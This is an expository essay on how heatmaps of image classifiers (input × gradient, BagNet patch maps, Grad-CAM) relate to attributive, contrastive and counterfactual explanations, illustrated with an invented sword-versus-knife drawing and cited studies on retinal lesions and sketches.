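# Turning localised heatmaps into counterfactual statements about image classifier decisions

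## What do a heatmap and a counterfactual statement each claim?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as sword, knife or umbrella. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are trained by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights until the labels are mostly right. Nobody writes the rules for getting from pixels to a label, and a person can't find the reason for a label by looking at the weights. Since the early 2010s, researchers have therefore drawn heatmaps, often called saliency maps, which score each part of an image by how much it mattered to the classifier's output.

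People read heatmaps as reasons for a classifier's decision. Suppose a network labels a line drawing a sword, and the heatmap is bright around the tip. Someone looking at both might write that the drawing is a sword because of the curved edges at its tip, and that it is not a knife because no straight edge meets a curved one. Much of that explanation did not come from the heatmap. To work out how much, we need to be fairly precise about what the numbers in a heatmap measure and what claims the writer would have to defend.

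### Scores, probabilities and maps

Given a picture $x$ and a list of $N$ classes, the network computes $N$ numbers, one per class. These are the class scores, or logits, and the predicted class is whichever has the highest. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, write this as $\hat{y} = f(x)$ and $P = \arg\max \hat{y}$. Class scores can be negative and have no fixed scale, so a last step usually turns them into probabilities. The standard recipe, softmax, raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total:

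$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Divide the sword's probability by the knife's and the total cancels, which leaves $e^{s_{\text{sword}} - s_{\text{knife}}}$. The difference in the exponent is the margin: the score of the predicted class minus the score of the counter class, the one that lost and that somebody is asking about. A margin of 2 makes the sword about 7.4 times as probable as the knife, and it does so whether the two scores are 3 and 1 or 12 and 10. So a mark in the drawing can push the sword score up a long way and still do nothing for the sword against the knife, if it pushes the knife score up just as far. (A handle might well be such a mark.)

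Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, define a heatmap as a rule that assigns every pixel $p$ a value $h_p$, usually computed from the classifier's score for a class. The values can be displayed as an image. Even random numbers satisfy this definition. The paper shows three heatmaps of a handwritten 3: a random one, one that covers the whole digit, and one that highlights the horizontal bar and the gap on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke. The second correctly shows where the digit is but is useless as an explanation, because those pixels alone do not separate a 3 from an 8 or a 9. A localised heatmap, whose high scores fall on small, distinct regions, at least gives a reader a starting point for explaining the classification.

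### Contribution and sensitivity

Two different quantities go by the name of importance. Contribution is how much of the class score a region accounts for. Sensitivity is how far the class score would move if the region changed slightly. With $f(x)$ now standing for the score of one class, the formulas are:

$$\text{contribution:}\quad h_p = x_p \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_p} \qquad\qquad \text{sensitivity:}\quad h_p = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_p} \right|$$

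The sensitivity formula is a derivative (for a colour image, it combines the derivatives of the three colour channels). Taking its absolute value discards the sign, so if a pixel is bright in the heatmap, darkening it in the image could either raise or lower the sword score.

The contribution formula, known as input × gradient, is the simplest of a family. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains that the product is exactly a feature's contribution when the model is linear, and that the method extends this intuition to nonlinear networks. Other methods require the heatmap's pixel values to add up to the class score, $\sum_p h_p = f(x)$. Samek and his co-authors favour one of these, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network, keeping the total the same at each layer. A pixel can then get a negative value, which marks it as evidence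 against the class. BagNet, the network presented in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), computes separate evidence for every class from each small patch, so the design itself provides a heatmap.

A linear model of two investments in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution. Another pound put into the second investment returns about ten times as much as another pound put into the first, so the total is more sensitive to the second. How much each investment contributes to the present total also depends on how much money is already in it.

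Contribution and sensitivity can rank features in opposite orders. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses the example $Y = \sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$. When both inputs are zero, the output is 1 and comes entirely from the cosine, so $X_2$ makes the whole contribution. The derivatives at that point are 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, so the output is sensitive only to $X_1$. Contribution is also measured in units of output, while sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input.

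For image classifiers the more worrying case is a score that has levelled off. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) works through a one-variable example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Let $F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the feature is responsible for the entire output, since without it $F$ would be 0. Yet the derivative at $x = 2$ is zero. A sword tip so plain that no small change to it would matter could in the same way stay dark on a sensitivity map while carrying the decision. (The 2017 paper calls the requirement that plain gradients violate "sensitivity", an unlucky name, because it is a demand on measures of contribution.)

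Neither sensitivity nor contribution quite supports the sentence about the sword. Sensitivity seems closer, because it concerns what would happen if the input changed, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods* describes such measures as aiming to show how to change the input for a desired change in the output. But it covers only infinitesimally small changes. Turning a curved tip into a knife's tip means switching many pixels fully from ink to paper or back, and the slope at the starting point is a poor guide over that distance. Contribution also involves a comparison, because it measures a region against a reference. For input × gradient, the reference is a pixel value of zero, which often amounts to empty background. So a high contribution at the tip means, roughly, that the tip raised the sword score more than empty background would have. The person who wrote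 about the knife was comparing it with a knife's tip in the same place.

### Why P? What if? Why P, rather than Q?

AlRegib and Prabhushankar sort explanations by the question they answer, with $P$ for the predicted class and $Q$ for a contrasting one. Their questions give three kinds of statement about the drawing:

- An **attributive statement** answers "Why P?" The network labelled the drawing a sword because of the curved edges at its tip.
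- A **contrastive statement** answers "Why P, rather than Q?" The network labelled it a sword rather than a knife because of the curved edges at its tip.
- A **counterfactual statement** answers "What if?" Had a straight edge met a curved one at the tip, the network would have labelled the drawing a knife.

The attributive statement is about the sword score. The contrastive statement is about the margin, which is the sword score minus the knife score, and it requires that the curved edges raised the sword score more than the knife score. The counterfactual statement is the most demanding because it requires that, after the change, the margin is negative and no third class scores higher than both.

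Their own example is a photograph of a spoonbill. A child asks "Why spoonbill?" and gets a map that highlights the bird's body and head. An ornithologist, who knows that flamingos share the pink colour and round body, asks why it is a spoonbill rather than a flamingo. The answer is then the lack of an S-shaped neck. If the question is why it is a spoonbill rather than a fox, the map highlights the whole bird. In a companion sketch of the "What if?" question, altering the legs or the neck changes the network's prediction to flamingo, but altering the body does not, even though the child's map highlighted the body. These are toy illustrations, not measurements, but they show how a region can be a good answer to "Why P?" and still be the wrong place to intervene.

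The two authors call all these explanations "observed", meaning that the network has already decided and nobody alters the picture. They acknowledge that a "Why P?" map shows correlations, not causes. Their "What if?" map has the same limitation. For a photograph of a bullmastiff and a cat, they ask what would happen if the dog were absent, and the map highlights the cat. They make this map by flipping the sign of the gradients in Grad-CAM, a common method for drawing coarse heatmaps. Nobody removed the dog and ran the network on the edited picture, so the map is a guess at the outcome, though perhaps a good one.

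They also argue that the three answers together make an explanation complete. To prove this, they take two classes whose probabilities add up to 1, split each according to whether the relevant features were used, and match the resulting terms to the three questions. The algebra is correct, but it would hold for any set of features, because a set and its complement always account for all the probability. The proof therefore shows that the three questions cover every class probability, but it cannot show that a particular map answers any of them correctly.

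### What the counterfactual commits one to

The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from work on automated decisions and data-protection law. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted an explanation that a lender could give a rejected applicant without disclosing its algorithm. In their example, an applicant is told that the loan was refused because their income was £30,000, and that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The general form is that the system returned score $p$ because certain variables had the values $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, and would have returned $p'$ if those variables had had the values $v_1', v_2', \ldots$ and all others had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, so that the statement describes the "closest possible world" with the other outcome. Wachter et al.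 add that describing several nearby worlds may help a person more than describing only the nearest one.

Such a statement is about the system, whatever the world is like. The paper's formula for it is "If q were false, S would not believe p", and a footnote gives the example of someone who trusts a person because they are a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief that the person is trustworthy, even if that belief is foolish. Likewise, a network might answer knife wherever a straight edge meets a curved one. The statement about the drawing would then be true of the network even if half the knives in the world had no such corner. A more common problem is a statement that describes knives well but doesn't describe the network at all. A statement is faithful if it is true of what the classifier used, and convincing if it merely fits what the reader knows about knives.

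The definition is harder to apply to images than to loan applications, which list income as a separate variable. No pixel in a drawing is the variable "curved edges at the tip", so somebody has to decide which pixel changes count as changing that feature and which violate the requirement that everything else stay the same. For example, straightening one edge of a blade may also make the blade narrower. Preferring small changes also causes problems if smallness is measured in pixels, because a minimal change to an image can flip a network's answer in a way that means nothing to a person. Such changes are called adversarial perturbations, and sensitivity can be used to make them. A list of the altered pixel values would fit the definition exactly without identifying any feature a person could name.

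### Rather than a knife

Philosophers studied the phrase "rather than" well before heatmaps existed. Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* begins with a famine in India. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought did not. To explain that, one has to cite the government's failure to store food. The event is the same in both cases, but it is contrasted with a different foil, Lipton's equivalent of a classifier's counter class. A cause that explains an event against one foil may not explain it against another.

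Lipton rejects what he calls the exclusion model, which answers a contrastive question by explaining the event and adding that, since it happened, the foil could not have. If the model were right, whatever explained why Johnson rather than Christie won a race would also explain why Johnson rather than Williams won. But suppose the race took place at high altitude, which suits Johnson and Williams but not Christie. Then the altitude explains Christie's defeat but not Williams's. Going from a plain heatmap to "and therefore it is not a knife" applies the exclusion model to pixels. The heatmap for the sword score is the same whether the question is about knives, umbrellas or spoons, so it can hardly contain the particular answer to each.

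Lipton's replacement is the difference model, under which an explanation should cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones contracted paresis, provided Jones did not also have syphilis. By the same standard, the curved edges explain "sword rather than knife" only if the network does not also use curved edges at the tip as evidence for a knife. Many knives curve near the tip, so this condition could fail, and the heatmap for "sword" does not show whether it holds.

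Lipton admits that the model works most smoothly with two actual cases to compare, and a single drawing with its label offers only one. He suggests that the foil is often a stand-in. Ideally we would compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, but nobody can observe that world, so we use Jones instead. Naming a foil also makes the question less vague. Asking what would have been different if the network had output "knife", with the rest of the drawing as it is, allows far fewer answers than asking what would have been different if it had not output "sword". With a classifier, anybody with access to the network can run the experiment that Lipton describes as out of reach, by redrawing the tip, feeding in the new picture and reading off the label.

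### Something present, something absent

The sentence about the drawing has two halves. The first, "It is a sword because of the curved edges at its tip", cites ink that is present, so the heatmap can score it. The second, "It is not a knife because no straight edge meets a curved one", cites the absence of a feature that would have favoured the counter class, so there is no ink to score. This second half means that if the drawing had contained such a corner, the knife score would have risen relative to the sword score by enough to close the margin. Knowing whether that is true requires knowing how the network treats drawings that have the corner, which this drawing lacks.

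The second half does not follow from the first either, because the two halves are about different features. The network could rely on the curved edges and ignore corners entirely. A map can sometimes mark where a missing feature would have been, as the map of the 3 marked the gap on its left. But it does not show which feature was missing, so the reader has to decide whether the absence that mattered was that of a stroke, a dot or some other feature. Input × gradient cannot mark even the place if the software stores blank paper as zero, because the product is then zero whatever the gradient.

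Getting from a map to a full counterfactual takes four steps:

1. **Locate.** Find the region with the high scores. In the example, it is the tip.
2. **Name.** Say which property of the region mattered. The tip has curved edges, and it also has a point, an angle, a line thickness and a position on the page.
3. **Contrast.** Bring in the counter class, and claim that the property did more for the sword than for the knife.
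4. **Imagine the change.** Describe an altered drawing and predict the label it would get.

An ordinary heatmap supplies the first step by showing where the relevant regions are. The viewer then has to name what those regions show. AlRegib and Prabhushankar say of the spoonbill that people must take an "extra step" to get from the highlighted regions to a flat beak and a pink, round body. The contrast between sword and knife depends on both scores, so it requires either a second map or a map of the difference between them. A sensitivity map helps a little with the fourth step, but only for very small changes to the image. For larger changes, that step is a prediction about an image the network has not yet received.

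## How does someone get from a heatmap to "a sword, because of the curved edges at its tip"?

It is easiest to locate the region that mattered when a network computes its class scores region by region, as BagNet does. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced BagNet in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. It averages the patch scores for each class to get the class score, so anyone can see what each patch added. With such a network, locating the region involves very little guesswork, and most of the remaining doubt about the sword explanation comes from the later steps.

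### How BagNet scores a picture

BagNet is named after the "bag of words", which represents a document by how often each word occurs, ignoring word order. Before neural networks became dominant, many successful image classifiers treated pictures similarly. They counted how often each pattern in a vocabulary of small visual patterns appeared, and classified the picture from those counts. Brendel and Bethge put the best of these systems at up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Top-5 accuracy is a lenient measure that counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the five highest-scoring classes.

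BagNet has no fixed vocabulary. A neural network learns how to score each patch, and the calculation then runs as follows:

1. Take every square patch of a fixed size from the picture. Brendel and Bethge trained three versions, with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, on pictures 224 pixels wide.
2. Turn each patch into 2,048 numbers, using the same layers for every patch.
3. Combine those numbers, with learned weights, into one score per class. The sword scores of all the patches, laid out in their places, are the sword heatmap, and the knife scores are the knife heatmap.
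4. Average each heatmap to get the class score.
5. Apply softmax to turn the class scores into probabilities.

BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a standard image network whose layers repeatedly mix each point with its neighbours through filters three pixels wide, so that after many layers each output depends on a wide area. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of these filters with ones a single pixel wide, which limits each output to a patch of the chosen size without cutting up the picture. *This actually looks like that* (2024) puts the corresponding area for an unmodified ResNet-50 at 427 by 427 pixels, larger than a whole BagNet training picture.

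The heatmaps are exact because averaging and weighting can swap places. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, write this out for an $N \times N$ grid of patches. Let $F_d^{ij}$ be the $d$-th of the 2,048 numbers for the patch at position $(i,j)$, and $w_{dc}$ its weight for class $c$. Then the class score is

$$\ell_c = \sum_d w_{dc}\left(\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} F_d^{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_d w_{dc}\,F_d^{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} A_c^{ij}$$

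The first expression averages the numbers over the picture and then weights them, while the second weights them patch by patch and then averages. Both are sums, so the order makes no difference. $A_c$ is the heatmap for class $c$, and averaging it gives exactly the class score. With most networks, by contrast, someone has to choose a rule for dividing the score among the regions, and different rules give different maps.

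A patch score is easy to over-interpret. As *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022) observes, BagNet's training compares only the combined result with the correct label, so the patches have no labels of their own. A high sword score for the tip means only that adding this number to the average helped the network get pictures right, not that the network has classified the tip as a sword.

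BagNet's accuracy was a surprise in 2019. It reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with patches of 33 pixels, and 80.5% with patches of 17 pixels. The lower figure is about level with AlexNet, the 2012 network that persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. Restricting the network to patches still reduced accuracy somewhat and made it slower, at about 155 images a second against 570 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

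### An invented sword

Suppose a network of this kind divides the drawing of the sword into just four non-overlapping patches. The numbers below are invented.

| Patch | Sword score | Knife score | Added to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Blade | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Guard | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Whole drawing** | **2.5** (average) | **1.25** (average) | **1.25** (total) |

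Both class scores are averages over the same patches, so the margin splits up patch by patch as well. If patch $k$ scores $a_k$ for sword and $b_k$ for knife, then

$$s_{\text{sword}} - s_{\text{knife}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}(a_k - b_k)$$

The sword score is 1.25 higher than the knife score, and the tip accounts for 1.0 of that difference. The blade provides a fifth of the sword score, so it is part of the answer to "Why a sword?", but not to "Why a sword, rather than a knife?", because it adds just as much to the knife score. The claim that the network chose sword over knife mostly because of the tip is correct here, though incomplete.

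If we blank out the tip, and assume that an empty patch scores 0 for both classes, the averages become 1.25 for sword and 1.0 for knife. The classifier still labels the drawing a sword, by 0.25. It would therefore be wrong to infer that the drawing would not have been labelled a sword without its tip, even though the tip supplied 80% of the original margin. If we instead replace the tip with a knife's tip that scores 1 for sword and 4 for knife, the averages become 1.5 and 2.0, and the classifier labels the drawing a knife, by 0.5.

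These two edits remove the same thing and differ only in what replaces it. Let $d$ be the tip's sword score minus its knife score. The other three patches together favour the sword by one point, so the margin is $(d+1)/4$. The original tip has $d = 4$, empty paper has $d = 0$ and the knife's tip has $d = -3$. The knife wins only if $d$ falls below $-1$, meaning the new tip favours the knife by more than one point, and no third class scores higher. "Because of the tip" means that $d$ is currently large. To say what would happen without the tip, we need to know what $d$ would become, which depends on the replacement.

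Even blanking is not fully neutral, because the scores of 0 for sword and knife on empty paper were an assumption. A trained network's scores for empty paper depend on its training. If they were 0 for sword and 2 for knife, then $d$ would be $-2$, and erasing the tip would change the classification from sword to knife.

The zero point of a single heatmap is a bit arbitrary too. If we added 3 to the tip's score for every class, its score on the sword map would rise to 8 and it would look much brighter, but the margins and probabilities would not change. Training that depends only on the probabilities can't distinguish the two versions of the network. The tip's contribution to the margin is the same in both, which is a good reason to trust the last column of the table more than either score column.

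Real BagNet patches overlap, as *Patch Shortcuts* (2021) notes, because each patch starts less than a patch's width from the last. If patches 33 pixels wide start every 8 pixels in both directions, a pixel well inside the picture belongs to at least 16 patches. Redrawing the tip changes the score of every patch that touches it, including some that are mostly blade. The scores still average exactly to the class score, but no single patch corresponds to the tip, so the writer has to decide which patches to count.

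For changes that are far enough apart, the arithmetic stays simple. If $\delta_1, \delta_2, \ldots$ are edits to a picture $x$, and more than a patch's width separates them, then

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

The effect of making all the edits together is the sum of their separate effects. Swapping in the knife's tip lowers the sword's margin by 1.75 and blanking the guard lowers it by 0.25, so doing both lowers it by 2.0. Brendel and Bethge point out that, as a result, a picture of just five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, because a network of this kind doesn't take into account whether there is also a frame.

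A trained BagNet's decisions are probably less concentrated in a few patches than the decision in the invented drawing. Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch score with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, and with certain thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original. So the number of patches that favour a class seems to matter more than how strongly any one patch favours it. When a decision rests on many weak scores, a sentence that cites a single place omits most of the evidence, even if that place is the brightest on the map.

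### Giving the patch a name

The heatmap shows only that the tip patch scores 5 for sword. Within a patch, BagNet is as opaque as any other deep network. Brendel and Bethge state explicitly that by "interpretability" they mean only how evidence from patches combines into a decision. The curved edges could have produced the 5, but so could any of the tip's other properties, or some combination of them that nobody has a word for.

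BagNet's design rules out some of the candidate reasons. Rearranging the patches leaves the average unchanged, so position can't be part of the reason. The patch with the curved edges would add just as much to the sword score at the other end of the drawing. The words "at its tip" should therefore serve only to show where the edges are, though a reader may well assume that the edges matter because they are at the tip. For the same reason, the sword's length can't be part of the reason either, nor can any other proportion too large to fit inside a patch.

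A similar limit applies to the sentence about the knife. BagNet can respond to a straight edge meeting a curved one only if enough of both edges falls inside a square at most 33 pixels wide. If the curve is too gentle to distinguish from a straight line over that distance, the sentence can't be true of the network, even if it describes knives accurately.

Looking at more than one picture helps to choose among the remaining names. Brendel and Bethge searched ImageNet's validation images for the patches that scored highest for a given class, in pictures of that class and of other classes. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, the top patches often showed fingers against a greenish background. People who catch a tench tend to hold it up for the camera, so fingers predict the label well. For book jackets, the patches mainly showed the text on the cover.

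The high-scoring patches from the wrong classes are especially useful because they can show that a name is too narrow. Text on T-shirts and websites scored highly for the book jacket class, which suggests that the network responds to something closer to "printed text" than to "the cover of a book", the more natural description of a book jacket. The same method would work for the drawing. Someone could collect the highest-scoring sword patches from hundreds of sketches, and if many of them showed points with straight sides, "curved edges" would be the wrong name for the feature at the tip.

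A description can identify the right region of an image but name the wrong property of it. One of their photographs should have been labelled "cleaver", but the network classified it as "Granny Smith", the green apple, because of some cucumber at the top of the picture. "Because of the cucumber" identifies the right region, but the classification presumably didn't depend on its being cucumber. The three most predictive patches show green edges that look like the edges of an apple, and describing those edges makes the mistake understandable.

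*Patch Shortcuts* gets the noun part of the name from a second map, which assigns a type of object to each region of the picture, so the person reading the heatmap does not choose it. A patch counts as a shortcut for "car" if it scores highly on BagNet's car heatmap and the second map assigns it to something other than a car. The paper then describes building a dedicated set of test pictures for each suspected shortcut. Knowing what kind of object the network relied on still does not tell us which property of its appearance mattered.

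Another approach is to answer with an example instead of a description. Proto-BagNet, the network in *This actually looks like that*, compares patches of a new picture with prototypes, which are reference patches it learned during training. The explanation is that one patch resembles the other. Earlier prototype networks used ordinary ResNets, so each "patch" could draw on nearly the whole picture. The BagNet design keeps the prototypes small. But examples don't remove the naming problem. In a footnote about earlier prototype networks, Brendel and Bethge warn that two images can have similar internal representations without sharing any feature a person would recognise. A viewer who sees two sword tips side by side will assume that the network matched them on the most obvious visual similarity.

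A heatmap can also be exact and still hard to use. The *HIVE* (2021) user study asked people to pick the correct class of a bird photograph from four options using heatmaps, where guessing would give 25% accuracy. With BagNet's exact maps, they were right 45.6% of the time when the network's own prediction was correct and 32.0% when it was wrong. With Grad-CAM's approximate maps, they were right 71.2% of the time when the network was correct but only 26.4% when it was wrong. The task tests whether people can use the maps to identify birds, not whether they can describe what the maps show. Still, someone who can't tell which of four maps belongs to the correct bird will probably struggle to explain the decision.

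### Retinal lesions

Naming should work better when the regions are small and experts already have words for what is in them. The sparse BagNet that Djoumessi and colleagues built provides a test of this.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and its early signs are small lesions such as haemorrhages. Doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (the most advanced).

An ordinary BagNet, trained on photographs of the retina, produced cluttered heatmaps with positive and negative scores all over the eye. Djoumessi and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

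$$\text{Loss} = \text{CE}(y, p_y) + \lambda \sum_{i,j,c} \left|A_c^{ij}\right|$$

The first term, cross-entropy, is the standard penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The second penalises the size of every patch score in every class, weighted by $\lambda$, so small scores that contribute little to accuracy shrink towards zero. This changes the classifier itself, so the cleaner map is still an exact account of its decisions, whereas hiding weak scores after training would change only the map.

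The penalty slightly reduced accuracy. In deciding whether a patient's disease was at grade 2 or above, the sparse network was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary BagNet and 94.2% for a ResNet-50. It also detected only 75.0% of the cases, compared with 81.0% for the ResNet-50.

An ophthalmologist marked the lesions in 15 test images. Of the patches that the sparse BagNet gave positive scores, 79.1% contained a lesion, up from 21.9% for the ordinary BagNet. When the ophthalmologist looked again at the few apparent false alarms, she decided that almost all of them probably contained a lesion she had missed. That is encouraging, but it was not an independent check, because she was re-examining patches that the network had already picked out.

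With a map like this, "because of the lesion here" is fairly safe to write, and certainly safer than "because of the curved edges". The word "lesion" comes from a specialist who marked the images without needing the heatmap, and it fits most of the places the network used. But this doesn't establish which property of a lesion the network responds to, and a small dark spot that was not a lesion might score just as highly.

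The same experiments show that empty regions can carry evidence. In diseased eyes, only 37.4% of the non-zero pixels on the sparse network's map favoured disease. The rest favoured health, probably because most of the background contained no lesions. If a BagNet trained on drawings treated empty paper this way, the assumption that a blank tip scores 0 for both classes would be false.

A network that produces sparse heatmaps can also make systematic mistakes. When the researchers trained theirs to predict all five grades, it never recognised grade 3 and missed most cases of grade 4, usually calling them grade 2. They suspect that the design can't detect the larger lesions in those grades. Overall accuracy was still close to the ResNet-50's (85.0% against 86.2%) because grades 3 and 4 made up only about 4% of the images. For a misgraded eye, the heatmap would accurately show where the network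 found evidence for the wrong grade.

### Line drawings

Line drawings have little of the colour and texture that a patch-based network can use in photographs. Brendel and Bethge expected networks trained on natural photographs to fail on cartoon-like pictures, which lack the details those networks rely on, such as fur and typewriter keys. A network that classifies sketches has to learn from the lines.

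The usual heatmap methods are also hard to use on drawings. *SketchXAI* (2023) compared several of them, including Grad-CAM, on photographs and sketches, and found that they tended to highlight most of a sketch. A sketch has few marks, and the person drawing it has already left out most of what doesn't matter. If the heatmap highlights the whole sword, the writer can cite it as evidence that the tip, the guard or the handle mattered.

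BagNet's small patches might help with this. Theodorus, Nauta and Seifert (2019), in *Evaluating CNN interpretability on sketch classification*, compared BagNet with black-box networks on a set of human sketches. According to Singh, Imtiaz and Blagojevic (2023), in *Towards an Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Sketched Diagram Recognition*, they ranked the networks by a "heatmap interpretability score", based on heatmaps of the regions that distinguish one class from another, and BagNet scored well above the others. Theodorus and his co-authors also ran a user study to test how interpretable people found BagNet.

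The result supports using BagNet for the first step, since a clearer map makes the evidence easier to locate. It doesn't show that the later steps work, because any score that depends only on heatmaps would be the same whether a person looked at the tip and wrote "curved edges" or "sharp point".

Later work on sketches has mostly moved from patches to strokes. *SketchXAI* treats the stroke as the basic unit of an explanation, and *What Sketch Explainability Really Means for Downstream Tasks?* presents a map that assigns importance to whole strokes and works with any pre-trained model. Strokes are more natural to describe in a sentence than squares of pixels. "The line along the left of the tip" refers to something the person drew, and an experimenter can delete or redraw it without cutting through its neighbours. Someone still has to work out whether the line mattered for its curve, its length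 or its direction.

Singh, Imtiaz and Blagojevic avoid that problem by naming the properties before training. Their classifier decides whether a pen stroke in a diagram is text or part of a shape. Its inputs come from a library of 114 measurements, such as a stroke's curvature, direction and intersections with other strokes, rather than from pixels. They explain its decisions with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes by averaging the effect of adding it to different combinations of the others. In one case the classifier mistook a text stroke for a shape. According to SHAP, the density of the strokes nearby had pushed the decision towards "shape", while the length of the next stroke had pushed it towards "text".

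Here the explanation uses features that already have names, and "curvature" has an exact definition. Accuracy was between 92% and 96% on the various sets of diagrams, though the classifier only had to separate two classes. However, the classifier can use only the features its designers thought to measure. It could rely on a straight edge meeting a curved one only if somebody had already written a formula for that. Image networks became popular largely because they find useful patterns without such formulas, but as a result those patterns don't come with names.

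### Ordinary networks

Few people use BagNet for everyday classification, so it matters how much of this applies to networks without the patch restriction. Brendel and Bethge found that the class scores of the 33-pixel BagNet correlated at 0.88 with those of VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014. When they scrambled photographs into textures that kept the local patterns but destroyed the overall shapes, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find such pictures very hard to recognise.

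They also used BagNet's heatmaps to choose which parts of a picture to hide from other networks. They hid the 100 highest-scoring squares, each 8 pixels wide, which cover about an eighth of the picture. Hiding the squares that scored highest on the 17-pixel BagNet's heatmaps cut a ResNet-50's average probability for the leading class to 0.263. The best of four standard heatmap methods, computed on the ResNet-50 itself, cut it only to 0.379. So the regions that matter to BagNet often matter to other networks too, and its heatmaps can be a reasonable guide to those regions.

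The effects of separate edits add up exactly in BagNet, but not in other networks. When Brendel and Bethge tested other networks, they found that parts of the image more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted in VGG-16, but interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

When parts of a drawing interact, we have to make further choices to fill in the table for the sword. Suppose a network adds 2 points to the sword score only when a drawing has both a sword's tip and a guard. Erasing either one removes 2 points, but erasing both also removes only 2. Whether the tip contributed 2 points, 1 or none depends on how we divide the points between the two parts, and so does the tip's share of the margin over the knife.

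## Can a heatmap show why one class won over another?

"Sword rather than knife" is a claim about two class scores. The obvious way to support it is to compare a heatmap for each class, but the two maps often look the same. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (Vermeire and Martens, 2020) uses layer-wise relevance propagation to draw maps for chihuahua, French bulldog and tennis ball from a photograph that a network had classified as a chihuahua. The three maps are almost indistinguishable. The dog's eyes and nose may be evidence for a chihuahua, but it is hard to see how they could be evidence for a tennis ball.

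Other methods have the same problem. *CASE* (2025) shows nearly identical Grad-CAM maps for a network's first and second choices, and proposes measuring how much the highest-scoring regions of two such maps overlap. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a photograph of a screwdriver to which a network assigned a probability of 0.49 for screwdriver and 0.38 for syringe. The two Grad-CAM maps were so alike that, without labels, a reader could hardly have told which map belonged to which class.

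Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, attribute the similarity between the maps to features that the classes share. The Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. The blue body raises both scores, so it is bright on both maps. Each map correctly shows what raised its own score, but neither highlights the wings. The blade in the invented sword example likewise added as much to the knife score as to the sword score.

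Shared features are a less convincing explanation for the tennis ball, where the display may be partly responsible. Software often gives each map its own colour scale, so a map of tiny values can look as vivid as a map of large ones.

### Grad-CAM and its negated version

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their method for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the picture. A late layer of such a network produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each records where in the picture some learned pattern appears, and how strongly. In VGG-16 the grids are 14 cells wide and 14 high. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight and adds them up:

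$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_k^{ij}} \qquad\qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score of class $c$, $A_k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ is the number of cells in it. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average slope of the class score with respect to that feature map, so it is large if strengthening the pattern a little would raise the score a lot. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves only the evidence in favour of the class. The method is related to input × gradient, but works on the late layer instead of the pixels.

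Selvaraju and his co-authors described their maps as class-discriminative, meaning that they differ from class to class. Much of their evidence comes from pictures with two different objects. They showed 43 people maps for photographs with exactly two labelled objects and asked which object each map depicted. People answered correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by a sharper pixel-level map, and 44.44% of the time with the sharper map alone. Even coarse maps can separate a dog from a cat because the animals occupy different parts of a photograph, but sword and knife are rival labels for the same lines.

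The paper also proposes the sign-flipped map that AlRegib and Prabhushankar later used for "What if?" questions, and calls it a "counterfactual explanation":

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}-\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_k^{ij}}$$

The weighted sum only changes sign, so the new map consists of exactly the values that ReLU set to zero in the old one. It marks the regions that count against class $c$. According to Selvaraju and colleagues, removing the content of those regions would raise the network's confidence in $c$.

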